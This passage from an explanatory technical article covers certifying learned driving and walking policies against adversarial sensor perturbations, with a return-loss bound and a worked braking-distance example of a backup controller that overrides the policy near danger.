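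In a game with a few discrete actions, certifying actions can also protect the return. If no allowed perturbation can change any action, the game plays out exactly as it would without an attack. If even one action is uncertified, this guarantee fails, because everything after that action may be different. A car's steering angle is continuous and will almost always change a little under attack, so a proof must also track how small deviations accumulate as the car moves.

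The same paper proves a general limit on the loss of expected return. Let $d$ be the largest change, over all states, that a perturbation can make to the probability of any set of actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{loss} \le 2\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) d$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bound multiplies $d$ by 19,802, while the highest possible return is only 100. The bound is therefore useful only if $d$ is below about 0.5%. Even when $d$ is 0.1%, it allows a loss of about 20 points out of 100. It justifies the penalty on changed actions but is far too loose to be used for approving a car.

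The defences from 2025 and 2026 have been tested but not formally certified. The two driving methods limit the average change in action over the training data, which still allows a large change at one dangerous moment. The evidence for the robustness of Zhang's humanoid, which has 29 joints and reads a map of 121 ground heights, also comes entirely from trials.

### A backup that takes over near danger

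Engineers can also leave the learned policy unproven and prove something about a much simpler controller that overrides it. Suppose a car acts ten times a second, can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and can always brake at 6. Before each action, the backup asks whether the car could still stop in time if the policy chose full acceleration. At 15 metres per second, the car would travel 1.5 metres during that step, reach 15.2 metres per second, and then need another 19.3 metres to stop:

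$$1.5 + \frac{15.2^2}{2\times 6} \approx 20.8$$

If the road is clear for at least 20.8 metres, the policy may act, because even its worst action leaves room to brake. Otherwise the backup brakes at once. As long as the car starts with enough room to stop, it will never hit a stationary obstacle ahead, even if an attacker completely controls the policy's output.

The proof assumes that the brakes perform as expected, the measured distance is correct and the obstacle stays still. On ice, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the car would need almost 58 metres to stop from 15.2 metres per second. If a false sensor reading overstates the clear distance by 5 metres, the car can hit the obstacle at up to 7.7 metres per second. Engineers can add a 5-metre margin if they know that errors never exceed this, but the car will then brake earlier in normal traffic too. Fan and colleagues point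 out that existing safety checks for driving policies typically assume correct observations. A backup that relies on the same falsified sensor as the policy may fail too.

Waymo's robotaxis show that a separate safety layer is practical on full-sized vehicles. Proving that such a layer prevents every avoidable crash is much harder than in the example, because pedestrians and other cars move and the proof has to assume some limit on how they move. If that limit allows for someone stepping out from behind every parked van, the car will drive very slowly.

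A car can brake to a stop, but a walking robot has no equally simple emergency action. If a two-legged robot freezes in mid-stride, it falls over. Its backup controller has to find a safe place for the next foot, so engineers would have to prove that the backup can recover from every posture the robot might be in when it takes over, on every kind of ground the robot might walk on.
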